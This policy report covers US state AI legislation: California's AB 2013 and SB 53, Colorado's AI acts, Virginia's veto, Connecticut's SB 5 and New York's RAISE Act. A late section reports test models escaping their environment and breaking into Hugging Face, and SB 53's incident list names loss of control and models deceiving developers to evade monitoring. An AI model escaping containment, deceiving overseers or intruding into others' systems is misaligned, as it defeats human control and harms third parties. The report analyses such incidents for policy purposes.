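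A week later the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, sided with California against xAI's free-speech claim. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public can find out about their AI systems, and that accurate information about these products helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens. The institute therefore wants courts to apply a relaxed test to laws that require such information. It says AB 2013 would pass because the law serves the state's interest in informing users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

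That test would be easier for the state to meet than the one Bernal used, and would make later transparency laws easier to defend. Strict scrutiny would be harder to meet and could threaten laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, as well as those requiring training-data summaries.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) also supports the law, on safety grounds. It argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against people using a model to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that the public cannot tell whether a developer has done this unless the developer discloses something about its data. The argument is sound, but AB 2013 would help only a little, because the closest topic on its list is data cleaning, which a developer could describe without mentioning weapons.

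In its September reply, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. The court heard oral argument on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI.

California has no easy answer to that, because some consumer could find a use for almost any fact about a model, including plain trade secrets. Bernal acknowledged that "consumer curiosity" is not usually enough to justify a disclosure law. The state stresses that AB 2013 asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. These points may be enough to win this appeal, but they would not settle how much detail a future law could require.

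The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision as of November 28, 2026. It is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it rules. In the meantime, developers still have to post their summaries.

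## Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut: three governors and the first broad AI laws

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that its rules didn't depend on whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Legislators in Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut wrote bills that focused on such uses, covering software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, however little computing went into it. Their governors had serious objections too. Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's bill in May 2024 and then spent two years trying to change it. Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, and Ned Lamont of Connecticut blocked two by threatening vetoes.

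### What Colorado's 2024 act would have required

The Colorado AI Act (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024) aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, age, disability or another protected trait. It covered any AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

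Colorado's law split the duties between developers, who make the AI systems it covered, and deployers, who use them. Suppose a software company sells a tenant-screening program to a large landlord. The company would have had to give the landlord a summary of the training data and describe the program's known limitations and how it had been tested for bias. It would also have had to publish how it managed the risk of discrimination. If it learned that the program had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers.

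The landlord would have had more duties, including a risk management program and an impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the software's purpose, the data it used, its performance and its risk of discrimination. The landlord would have had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software before making a decision, and give anyone it rejected the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with a human reviewer if technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could have skipped the risk program and the assessment under certain conditions.

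Both companies would have owed consumers "reasonable care", the same standard as in SB 1047. Courts would have presumed that a company took such care if it met the act's other requirements. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. It was a safety-measure law, although it addressed discrimination rather than catastrophe.

### Polis signs "with reservations"

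Polis, a Democrat, was an internet entrepreneur in the 1990s. The Sum & Substance reported in *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* that his administration had asked the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, to settle for a task force. In his signing letter, Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state laws that could hold back innovation. He also objected that the act regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", according to DLA Piper (2024).

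Polis's objection about intent was only partly right. American civil rights law already forbids some practices that unintentionally hurt a protected group, and the act covered only unlawful differences. The act also required reasonable care, so a company that had taken precautions could have defended itself after a bad result. His objection about complexity was stronger, since even a small software firm would have owed separate disclosures to its customers, the public and the state.

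He signed anyway, saying in a letter that he hoped to further a national conversation. The act would not take effect until February 1, 2026, which left 21 months to revise it. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* noted that he also used the letter to ask Congress for a federal approach that would "limit and preempt" differing state burdens.

The Consumer Technology Association had urged a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had told Polis that nobody had studied the gaps in existing law before writing a new one. IBM and Microsoft broadly supported the bill but suggested ways to narrow it. Workday, which sells human resources software, congratulated Polis on "a critical first step", according to Pluribus News, even though the act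 would have regulated software used in hiring.

### How delay weakened the act

A week after the signing, a group of trade associations wrote to Polis that most of their concerns "remain unaddressed" (AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024)). Local companies also objected. Bryan Leach, a prominent critic and chief executive of the Denver company Ibotta, wanted Colorado to remain "the best place to start and run businesses", according to Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight* (2024).

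On June 13, less than four weeks after the signing, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) promised in an open letter to revise the law. They cited complaints from "home grown businesses" that its definition of AI was too broad. Rodriguez had sponsored the act, and Phil Weiser, as attorney general, would enforce it. Weiser's office had earlier testified that the bill had too few guardrails, but in May 2025 he warned legislators against "moving ahead too quickly" (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*).

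That testimony was about a bill to delay the act, narrow it and exempt more small companies. Business groups and consumer advocates could not agree on the terms, and the bill died. When other Democrats tried to add a simple postponement to a different bill, Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, filibustered it.

Polis got another chance that August, when he called a special session to deal with a budget shortfall and put the AI act on the agenda. The Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, and 18 other organizations asked for a pause, according to Complete Colorado (2025), which the institute publishes. Legislators then considered two rival bills. Consumer and labor groups backed one that would have made developers and deployers jointly liable, so a victim of discrimination could collect full damages from either. Business groups preferred the other, which would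 have reduced compliance duties and confirmed that consumers could not sue under the act. The legislature could not settle the dispute and only delayed the start date to June 30, 2026.

The postponement gave opponents time to find other ways to stop the act. In December 2025 President Trump criticized the act in his order against state AI laws. By January 2026 the mayor of Denver and two other Colorado mayors had called for changes, according to Complete Colorado (2026). In April xAI sued Colorado on free-speech grounds, as it had sued California. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

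Delay was a subtler form of resistance than a veto, because opponents could say the state needed a few more months to get the details right without having to defend discrimination by software. It also meant that no company ever had to complete an impact assessment under the act, so neither side learned how it worked. When the legislature reopened the law in 2026, both sides were still relying on forecasts to argue about its costs.

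But others besides industry contributed to the delays. The act's sponsor agreed that it needed work, and the consumer side turned down compromises. The approaching deadline also put pressure on companies, because they would have faced the full 2024 act if the talks had failed.

### The 2026 replacement

Polis convened a task force that included technology companies, and it worked out a replacement, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. Rodriguez introduced the replacement as SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, thirteen days after its introduction. The 2024 act, which Weiser had complained "moved quickly" through the legislature, took four weeks to pass.

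The new law keeps many of the notices and drops most of the prevention, as Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) shows.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers owe reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk program and yearly impact assessment | Required of most deployers | Dropped |
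| Notice before a decision | A statement to the consumer about the system and its purpose | A notice to the consumer; a prominent link or posting is enough |
| After an adverse decision | The principal reasons, including the system's contribution | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's role |
| Human review on request | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
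| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |

Under the 2026 law, a rejected rental applicant can find out which program the landlord relied on and what kinds of data it used. The landlord no longer has to give her the principal reasons for the rejection, or check beforehand whether the program is unfair to people like her. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

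The law also settles the 2025 argument over liability, mostly in favor of business. In a discrimination case, courts will hold the developer and the deployer each responsible for their own share of the fault, and the law creates no new joint liability. But the law generally voids contracts that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. A large software vendor therefore can't use its bargaining power to pass its own liability to a landlord who uses its program as intended.

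SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Read literally, it leaves the 2024 act in place until then, six months past that act's start date. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the 2024 act in the meantime, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On November 20, 2026, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) described the 2024 act as "never implemented" and still gave January 1 as the start date for its replacement. xAI's lawsuit was still pending in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

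Business groups then asked for more time to comply with the replacement. For an October 26 hearing on Weiser's draft rules, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that the rules should not bind anyone until at least twelve months after their final publication. Weiser had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise would not bind later enforcement decisions. The request was reasonable, since companies would see the final rules only shortly before the deadline, but it would also have delayed the rules' obligations to late 2027 or beyond, more than three years after Polis signed the original act. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organizations asked Weiser for stronger rules.

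### Virginia's veto

Virginia's HB 2094 would have been the second broad law of this kind. It would have required developers and deployers to guard against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment, lending, health care, housing and insurance, according to Levi and Ridgway (2025), in *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025) noted that the bill was considered friendlier to business than Colorado's act. Deployers could have met its risk-management requirement by following a framework that industry already supported, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

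The bill narrowly passed both chambers in February 2025. Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, hours before his deadline. He called it "burdensome", especially for small companies, and said its rigid framework did not suit a fast-changing industry. He also warned that it would cost AI developers nearly $30 million, according to National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025). The effect on a given start-up would depend on how many companies shared that cost.

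Youngkin added that his administration had already taken steps to ensure the state government used AI responsibly. Those steps would not help someone rejected by a private employer's software, which was the situation HB 2094 addressed.

The role of lobbying is harder to trace in Virginia than in Colorado. The law firm Reed Smith wrote that the veto followed months of growing advocacy for faster AI development and deployment. This suggests that conditions favored a veto, but does not show that any particular company or association persuaded Youngkin.

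### Connecticut's two failed bills and the law that passed

Connecticut Senator James Maroney, whose bill was SB 2, had worked with Rodriguez on matching bills that other states could copy. As Colorado's bill neared its final votes in 2024, Lamont, a Democrat, said he would veto SB 2. It failed, and Rodriguez had to choose between dropping his own bill and making Colorado the only state with such a law. Lamont's threat also strengthened the argument in Colorado that state laws would create a patchwork, since matching laws in two states would have been a small step toward a common standard.

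Maroney tried again in 2025. The Senate passed a version of SB 2 that would have required companies to disclose their use of AI, but the House did not take it up after Lamont threatened another veto. He said the bill would damage the state's technology sector, according to CT Mirror (2025). Legislators instead made deepfake revenge pornography a crime and put $500,000 into an online AI academy.

In 2026 Lamont helped write Connecticut's bill, SB 5. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), published by his office, describes the law as a joint effort by Lamont, Maroney and Attorney General William Tong. The Senate passed it 32 to 4 in April, and the House passed it 131 to 17 on May 1. Law firms disagree about whether Lamont signed it on May 27 or May 29. He held a public ceremony on June 2.

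SB 5 covers more subjects than a law on consequential decisions would, but requires less of employers. It restricts companion chatbots for minors, protects whistleblowers at frontier AI developers and requires employers to disclose whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs. Its rules on AI in hiring apply to systems that employers deploy from October 2027. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) found that those rules require disclosure but no risk assessments, and that the law does not address "algorithmic discrimination". Lamont's opposition had delayed a law by two years, and the hiring rules he accepted left out the duties that had made Colorado's act contentious.

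### The governors' reasons, and whether party mattered

All three governors worried about driving away technology businesses. Polis mainly wanted one national rule, while Youngkin thought that a detailed law would soon be out of date. Lamont focused most on his own state. Their states' bills regulated uses of AI, the approach Newsom preferred, which was politically difficult because every bank, landlord and employer that used the software had a reason to object.

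In June 2024, Richards (2024) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Governor Polis's signing statement "sounded more like a veto" and presented it as a warning to other states.

Colorado's House passed the act 41 to 22 in 2024 on a largely partisan vote, but party explains less about the governors. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit saw Youngkin's veto as part of a Republican preference for innovation over safety rules, but Lamont had already threatened to veto a similar bill for similar reasons. In 2025, after a Republican-led U.S. House committee proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation, Polis's office told the Reason Foundation that it supported a national policy that would supersede state law. All three men had run businesses before they became governors, which may have shaped their views more than party did.

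Both Democrats eventually signed narrower laws that they had helped negotiate and that passed with large bipartisan majorities. Youngkin's term ended in January 2026, before either Democrat signed.

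## SB 53: the narrower law California passed a year later

The group of experts that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 finished its work on June 17, 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill but recommended requiring AI companies to publish information about their systems. Within a month, Senator Scott Wiener had rebuilt SB 53, a much smaller bill than SB 1047, around the group's advice. Newsom signed it that September.

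### "Trust but verify"

The report's motto was "trust but verify". It argued that the state should draw on companies' expertise, because they know the most about their own models, but that it also needs independent ways to check their safety claims. The group and its reviewers included both opponents of SB 1047, such as Fei-Fei Li and Ion Stoica, and supporters, such as Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, so both sides would have found the report awkward to dismiss.

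Newsom had asked for evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues replied that evidence includes simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as well as harms that have already happened. They also recommended policies that generate new evidence, which is a good answer to the argument that a state must have the data before it can pass a law requiring companies to collect it.

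Three historical cases supported the argument:

- Tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers likewise hold the fullest information about their models' risks, and the report's authors wanted policymakers and outside experts to have access to it, in a passage that appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).
- Energy policy showed that simulations can provide useful evidence, and that governments can use an industry's expertise while checking its claims independently.
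- The early internet showed that design and policy choices made at the start are hard to reverse, so safety should come in early.

The tobacco comparison is a little unfair to the leading AI developers, several of which had published alarming findings about their own models. It works better as a warning about the future, because a company that publishes voluntarily can stop when the findings become embarrassing. The internet comparison can also be used to argue against early legislation, since a bad early law can be as hard to undo as a bad early design.

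The report's advice on thresholds was less convenient for Wiener. According to the report, no single measure could identify every model worth regulating. The report cited the European Union's AI Act, which starts from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, but lets regulators consider other factors, such as how many businesses use a model. It also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build an influential and potentially risky model, while a revenue test might catch a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

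### From a computing bill to a transparency law

SB 53 began 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 on May 28. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill would also require the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. He noted that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar voluntary commitments.

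A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed making the bill tougher. It wanted yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 so that there would be enough auditors. It also wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, though the bill would not have required them to have that ability. The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare start-ups, despite the report's warning about such thresholds.

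Wiener's final amendments, on September 5, removed the audits and much else. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12 by 45 to 7, according to a preliminary count recorded that night by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The bill had drawn no opposition in the Senate before it regulated frontier developers. The Office of the Governor of California presented the law as good for both innovation and safety in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

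### Who must do what

Under SB 53, anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue is a "large frontier developer".

The smaller developers have light duties. With each new model, they must publish a report that gives the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with a website and a way to contact the company. They must also report critical safety incidents, respect the law's whistleblower protections and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

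Large frontier developers must also have a safety framework and review it every year. When they report on a new model, they must cover catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess it. A company that already publishes a "system card", a long document about a new model's abilities and risks, can include this information there.

The law also covers models that the public cannot use yet. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. In public documents, a developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. xAI complained that California's training-data law did not allow such redactions.

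A critical safety incident can take four forms:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

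Members of the public can report incidents too. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation. According to GovBuddy's copy of the law, they apply only to large frontier developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold and then hid a critical incident would break the law but face no fine under SB 53.

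### What California dropped

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous releases | Barred if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No bar | No bar |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; the state could seek damages | Civil penalties | Civil penalties |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down | Developers had to disclose whether they could | **Dropped** |
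| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | **Dropped** |
| Safety framework | Published with redactions; binding | Published with redactions | Published with redactions; binding on large developers |
| Internal use | Risk assessment before most uses | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent threats | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent threats |
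| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose jobs involve critical incident risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the thresholds | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

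The loss of the liability rules matters most. SB 1047 would have required developers to take the care a reasonable company would take, while SB 53 holds them to their own frameworks. A developer with a weak framework can therefore release a dangerous model and still comply with SB 53, as long as it follows that framework. A victim or the state might still sue for negligence, because SB 53 leaves other laws in place, but they could not rely on the duties that SB 1047 spelled out.

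SB 53's maximum fines are also smaller. SB 1047 covered only models with more than $100 million in computing costs, so its maximum penalty for a first violation would always have exceeded $10 million. SB 53's maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer just for failing to publish its framework, whereas SB 1047's penalties required harm or an imminent threat.

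SB 53 kept CalCompute, though still only as a plan that depended on the legislature funding it. The University of California registered its support for the bill.

### The September amendments

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported for the San Francisco Public Press that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. The legislature's record supports this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the cuts it listed were made "to address opposition concerns", though it did not say which company or association wanted each one.

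Besides ending the audits and cutting the maximum fine, the amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and removed the attorney general's power to redefine which companies were covered. They also barred cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which gave the companies limited preemption within California.

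Some changes after July favored the industry, but at least one made the bill stricter. The July text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the signed law lowered that number to 50.

The whistleblower section had the most people removed from its coverage. The July version protected employees and contractors, and barred developers from silencing outside firms that assessed their models. The final text protects only employees who work on critical incident risks. It excludes outside specialists hired to test a company's model by attacking it, who may be the first to find a serious danger.

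Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized these changes. The word "illusion" goes too far. Covered employees got real advantages:

- They can win attorney's fees if they sue successfully.
- Once they show that their warning contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.
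- Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on any investigation.

An older California law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct. An ordinary engineer at a large developer could use it to report that the company had ignored its own framework, because SB 53 makes that a violation. If she thought a model was about to help someone build a weapon, but the company had broken no law and had followed its framework, SB 53 would not protect her for telling the attorney general.

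Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a risky action may break a company's policy without breaking any law, and suggested that policymakers consider protecting a wider range of warnings. California followed this suggestion in SB 53 for one group of employees and left everyone else under the older rule.

### Where the companies stood

In its letter endorsing the bill, which the committee reprinted, Anthropic said it preferred a federal law but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It contrasted SB 53's disclosures with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Anthropic also warned that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programs and publish less. The argument is sensible, and making it required little of Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and system cards.

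In its August *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or had signed the EU's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had signed the code, and it said in the letter that it had been among the first developers of large language models to partner with the federal government. Its proposal would probably have let it satisfy California's law without doing much more.

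The legislature adopted a small part of this idea. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Signing a European code is not a substitute, and developers must still publish their frameworks.

In a joint letter, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet objected mainly that the bill exempted small developers of dangerous models, and they quoted the California Report's passage on DeepSeek. Their objection had some merit, since the revenue threshold went against the report's advice. But much of the industry had attacked SB 1047 in 2024 for threatening start-ups, and the committee counted the higher revenue threshold among its concessions to opponents, so probably no threshold would have satisfied all the critics.

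The three associations also asked for 60 days to fix a violation before the state could sue, which Colorado later gave companies under its own AI law. They wanted more flexibility when a company could not establish the facts of an incident within 15 days, although SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports. They also feared that hackers or foreign governments would steal the confidential summaries from the state. That is a fair worry about any office that collects descriptions of what dangerous models can do, and the law restricts access to staff who need to know.

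In a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, Chamber of Progress criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that Wiener had removed by July. The group also warned about paperwork for start-ups, though the law would cover few of them.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, two of the most vocal opponents of SB 1047, appear on neither the committee's list of SB 53's supporters nor its list of opponents. Meta praised the law after Newsom signed it. The companies probably objected less partly because SB 53 had no reasonable-care duty for modified open-weight models and no shutdown rule, which had been their strongest grounds for complaint about SB 1047.

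### The break-in that nobody had to report

In July 2026, about seven months after SB 53 took effect, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

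OpenAI disclosed the attack, although California's law did not require it to. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's list of critical incidents helps explain why. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a computer break-in normally causes neither. Deception counts only if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

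The July 2025 version of the bill might have covered the attack. It made loss of control reportable if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", and made deceiving the developer reportable without proof of a greater risk of catastrophe. Wiener's later amendments dropped the property damage wording and required that proof. Lawyers could have disputed whether Hugging Face's losses met the older definition, but OpenAI would have found it much harder to conclude that it had nothing to report.

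Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The bill would have required OpenAI to report the attack within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and the escape of a model that can break into other companies' computers is decent evidence that it did. The bill would also have required security measures and a shutdown capability before training. It would have required developers to assess a model's risks before using it internally, but with an exception for evaluation, which was what OpenAI was doing. SB 1047 would have given the state more information and more power after the break-in, but it is much less certain that it would have prevented the break-in.

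On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Constantin describes OpenAI as a former opponent of the law. The company is not on the Assembly committee's list of opponents, but it had asked for an easier way to comply, so its new position was still a considerable change. The proposal closely fits the incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI, and a law written around that incident could miss other kinds of accidents.

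OpenAI also began rewriting its safety rules after the attack. SB 53 does make a difference here, because the company must publish and justify any material change to its framework. Outsiders can then see whether a developer responded to an accident by tightening or loosening its promises.

The public still can't see how many critical incidents companies have reported, because the first yearly summary is not due until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) still treated basic questions as open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort the incident reports. It called SB 53 a "critical first step" and said California should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

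Several people who worked on that study have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, went to Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball went to OpenAI. Another contributor joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

### California sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state also alleges that the attack was foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot".

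SB 53 offers little support for such a claim. It does not require safeguards to be adequate, and the state had already said OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Bonta could use the law if OpenAI had broken its own framework or made a misleading statement about it, but the penalties would be small. Older laws, such as those on negligence and unfair business practices, fit the accusation better.

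SB 53 does not prevent such a case, since its duties add to those under other laws. It may even help slightly, because the legislature wrote in the opening findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to "foreseeable risks". A finding does not create a duty, but a lawyer for the state could quote this one in court as evidence that California expected AI companies to be careful.

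The lawsuit also exposes a weakness in the trade associations' best argument against SB 1047, that the law should punish whoever misuses a model. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was running its own models in its own test, and no outside criminal was directing them, so only the developer could be held responsible for the damage.

### Audits return, as an option

California returned to audits in September 2026 with SB 813, which creates a voluntary system of independent verification. The state has until May 1, 2027, to set the criteria for recognizing verification organizations, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). If someone sues an audited developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. That would give a careful company some reason to pay for an audit, but the law doesn't require careless companies to get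 one.

Moses also lists AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, among the state's current laws. It creates a registry that anyone who audits AI systems must join from 2029, and sets standards for auditors' independence and reports. It does not require developers to hire an auditor.

Newsom went further in an executive order on September 18, two months before Bonta's lawsuit. He told state agencies to speed up their work on the audit laws and to recommend by November 16 whether California should require independent verification, auditors stationed inside AI companies, "kill switches" and broader incident reporting. SB 1047 had contained versions of most of these ideas when he vetoed it. An executive order cannot impose them on developers, and an ordinary bill would usually not take effect until the January after it passed. For now, large developers in California must follow their published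 safety frameworks but don't have to let auditors check their compliance.

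## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier models, in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in California. Governor Kathy Hochul acted on the bill after SB 53 was signed, and she insisted on bringing it much closer to the California law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law that added compulsory audits. OpenAI supported the New York and Illinois laws, although in 2024 it had told California to leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government.

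### New York's two versions

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025. (AI industry money later funded opposition to Bores's run for Congress.) Like SB 1047, the version both houses passed barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". But the Carnegie Endowment grouped it with SB 53 and a Michigan bill as part of a shift toward transparency and away from liability after the controversy over SB 1047. All three bills would have made major developers publish their safety protocols.

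Hochul took until December to decide. If she had not signed the bill by the end of the year, it would have died without a formal veto, so she had strong bargaining power. She first proposed replacing nearly all of it with text modeled on SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides settled on California's text with several stricter provisions added.

Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes, known in New York as chapter amendments, in its next session. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the original "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

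New York's chapter amendments let a governor turn a bill she dislikes into a law she can accept, an option Newsom did not have with SB 1047. They also move the hardest bargaining into private negotiations after the legislature's public votes, which makes it difficult to trace a change to a particular company.

The original thresholds in this table come from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the final terms come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

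| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more than $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties need more than $500 million in yearly revenue too |
| Unsafe models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No limit on deployment |
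| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervising office | No dedicated office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The new revenue threshold matters most to young, well-funded laboratories with few customers. A laboratory that spends $150 million on computing to train a model but earns $50 million a year would have had all the duties of a large developer under the June text. The final text still requires such a laboratory to publish a short report on each new model and to report critical incidents, but the laboratory needs no safety framework and does not face the act's main penalties, which apply only to large developers.

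New York kept other provisions besides the 72-hour deadline. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk in their frameworks, while California requires them to describe only their "approach". Developers must also file a statement with the new office every two years, listing their main owners, and pay a share of the office's running costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

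The office's power to make rules may be the most important addition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) highlights this power. The act expressly allows the office to consider further reporting and publication requirements, so a developer that was content with the final text could have more duties in a few years without another vote by the New York legislature. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions that decide which companies SB 53 covers.

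### Who pressed for the changes

In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the weaker text to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' desire for stronger guardrails. The companies and investors who publicly objected had different complaints.

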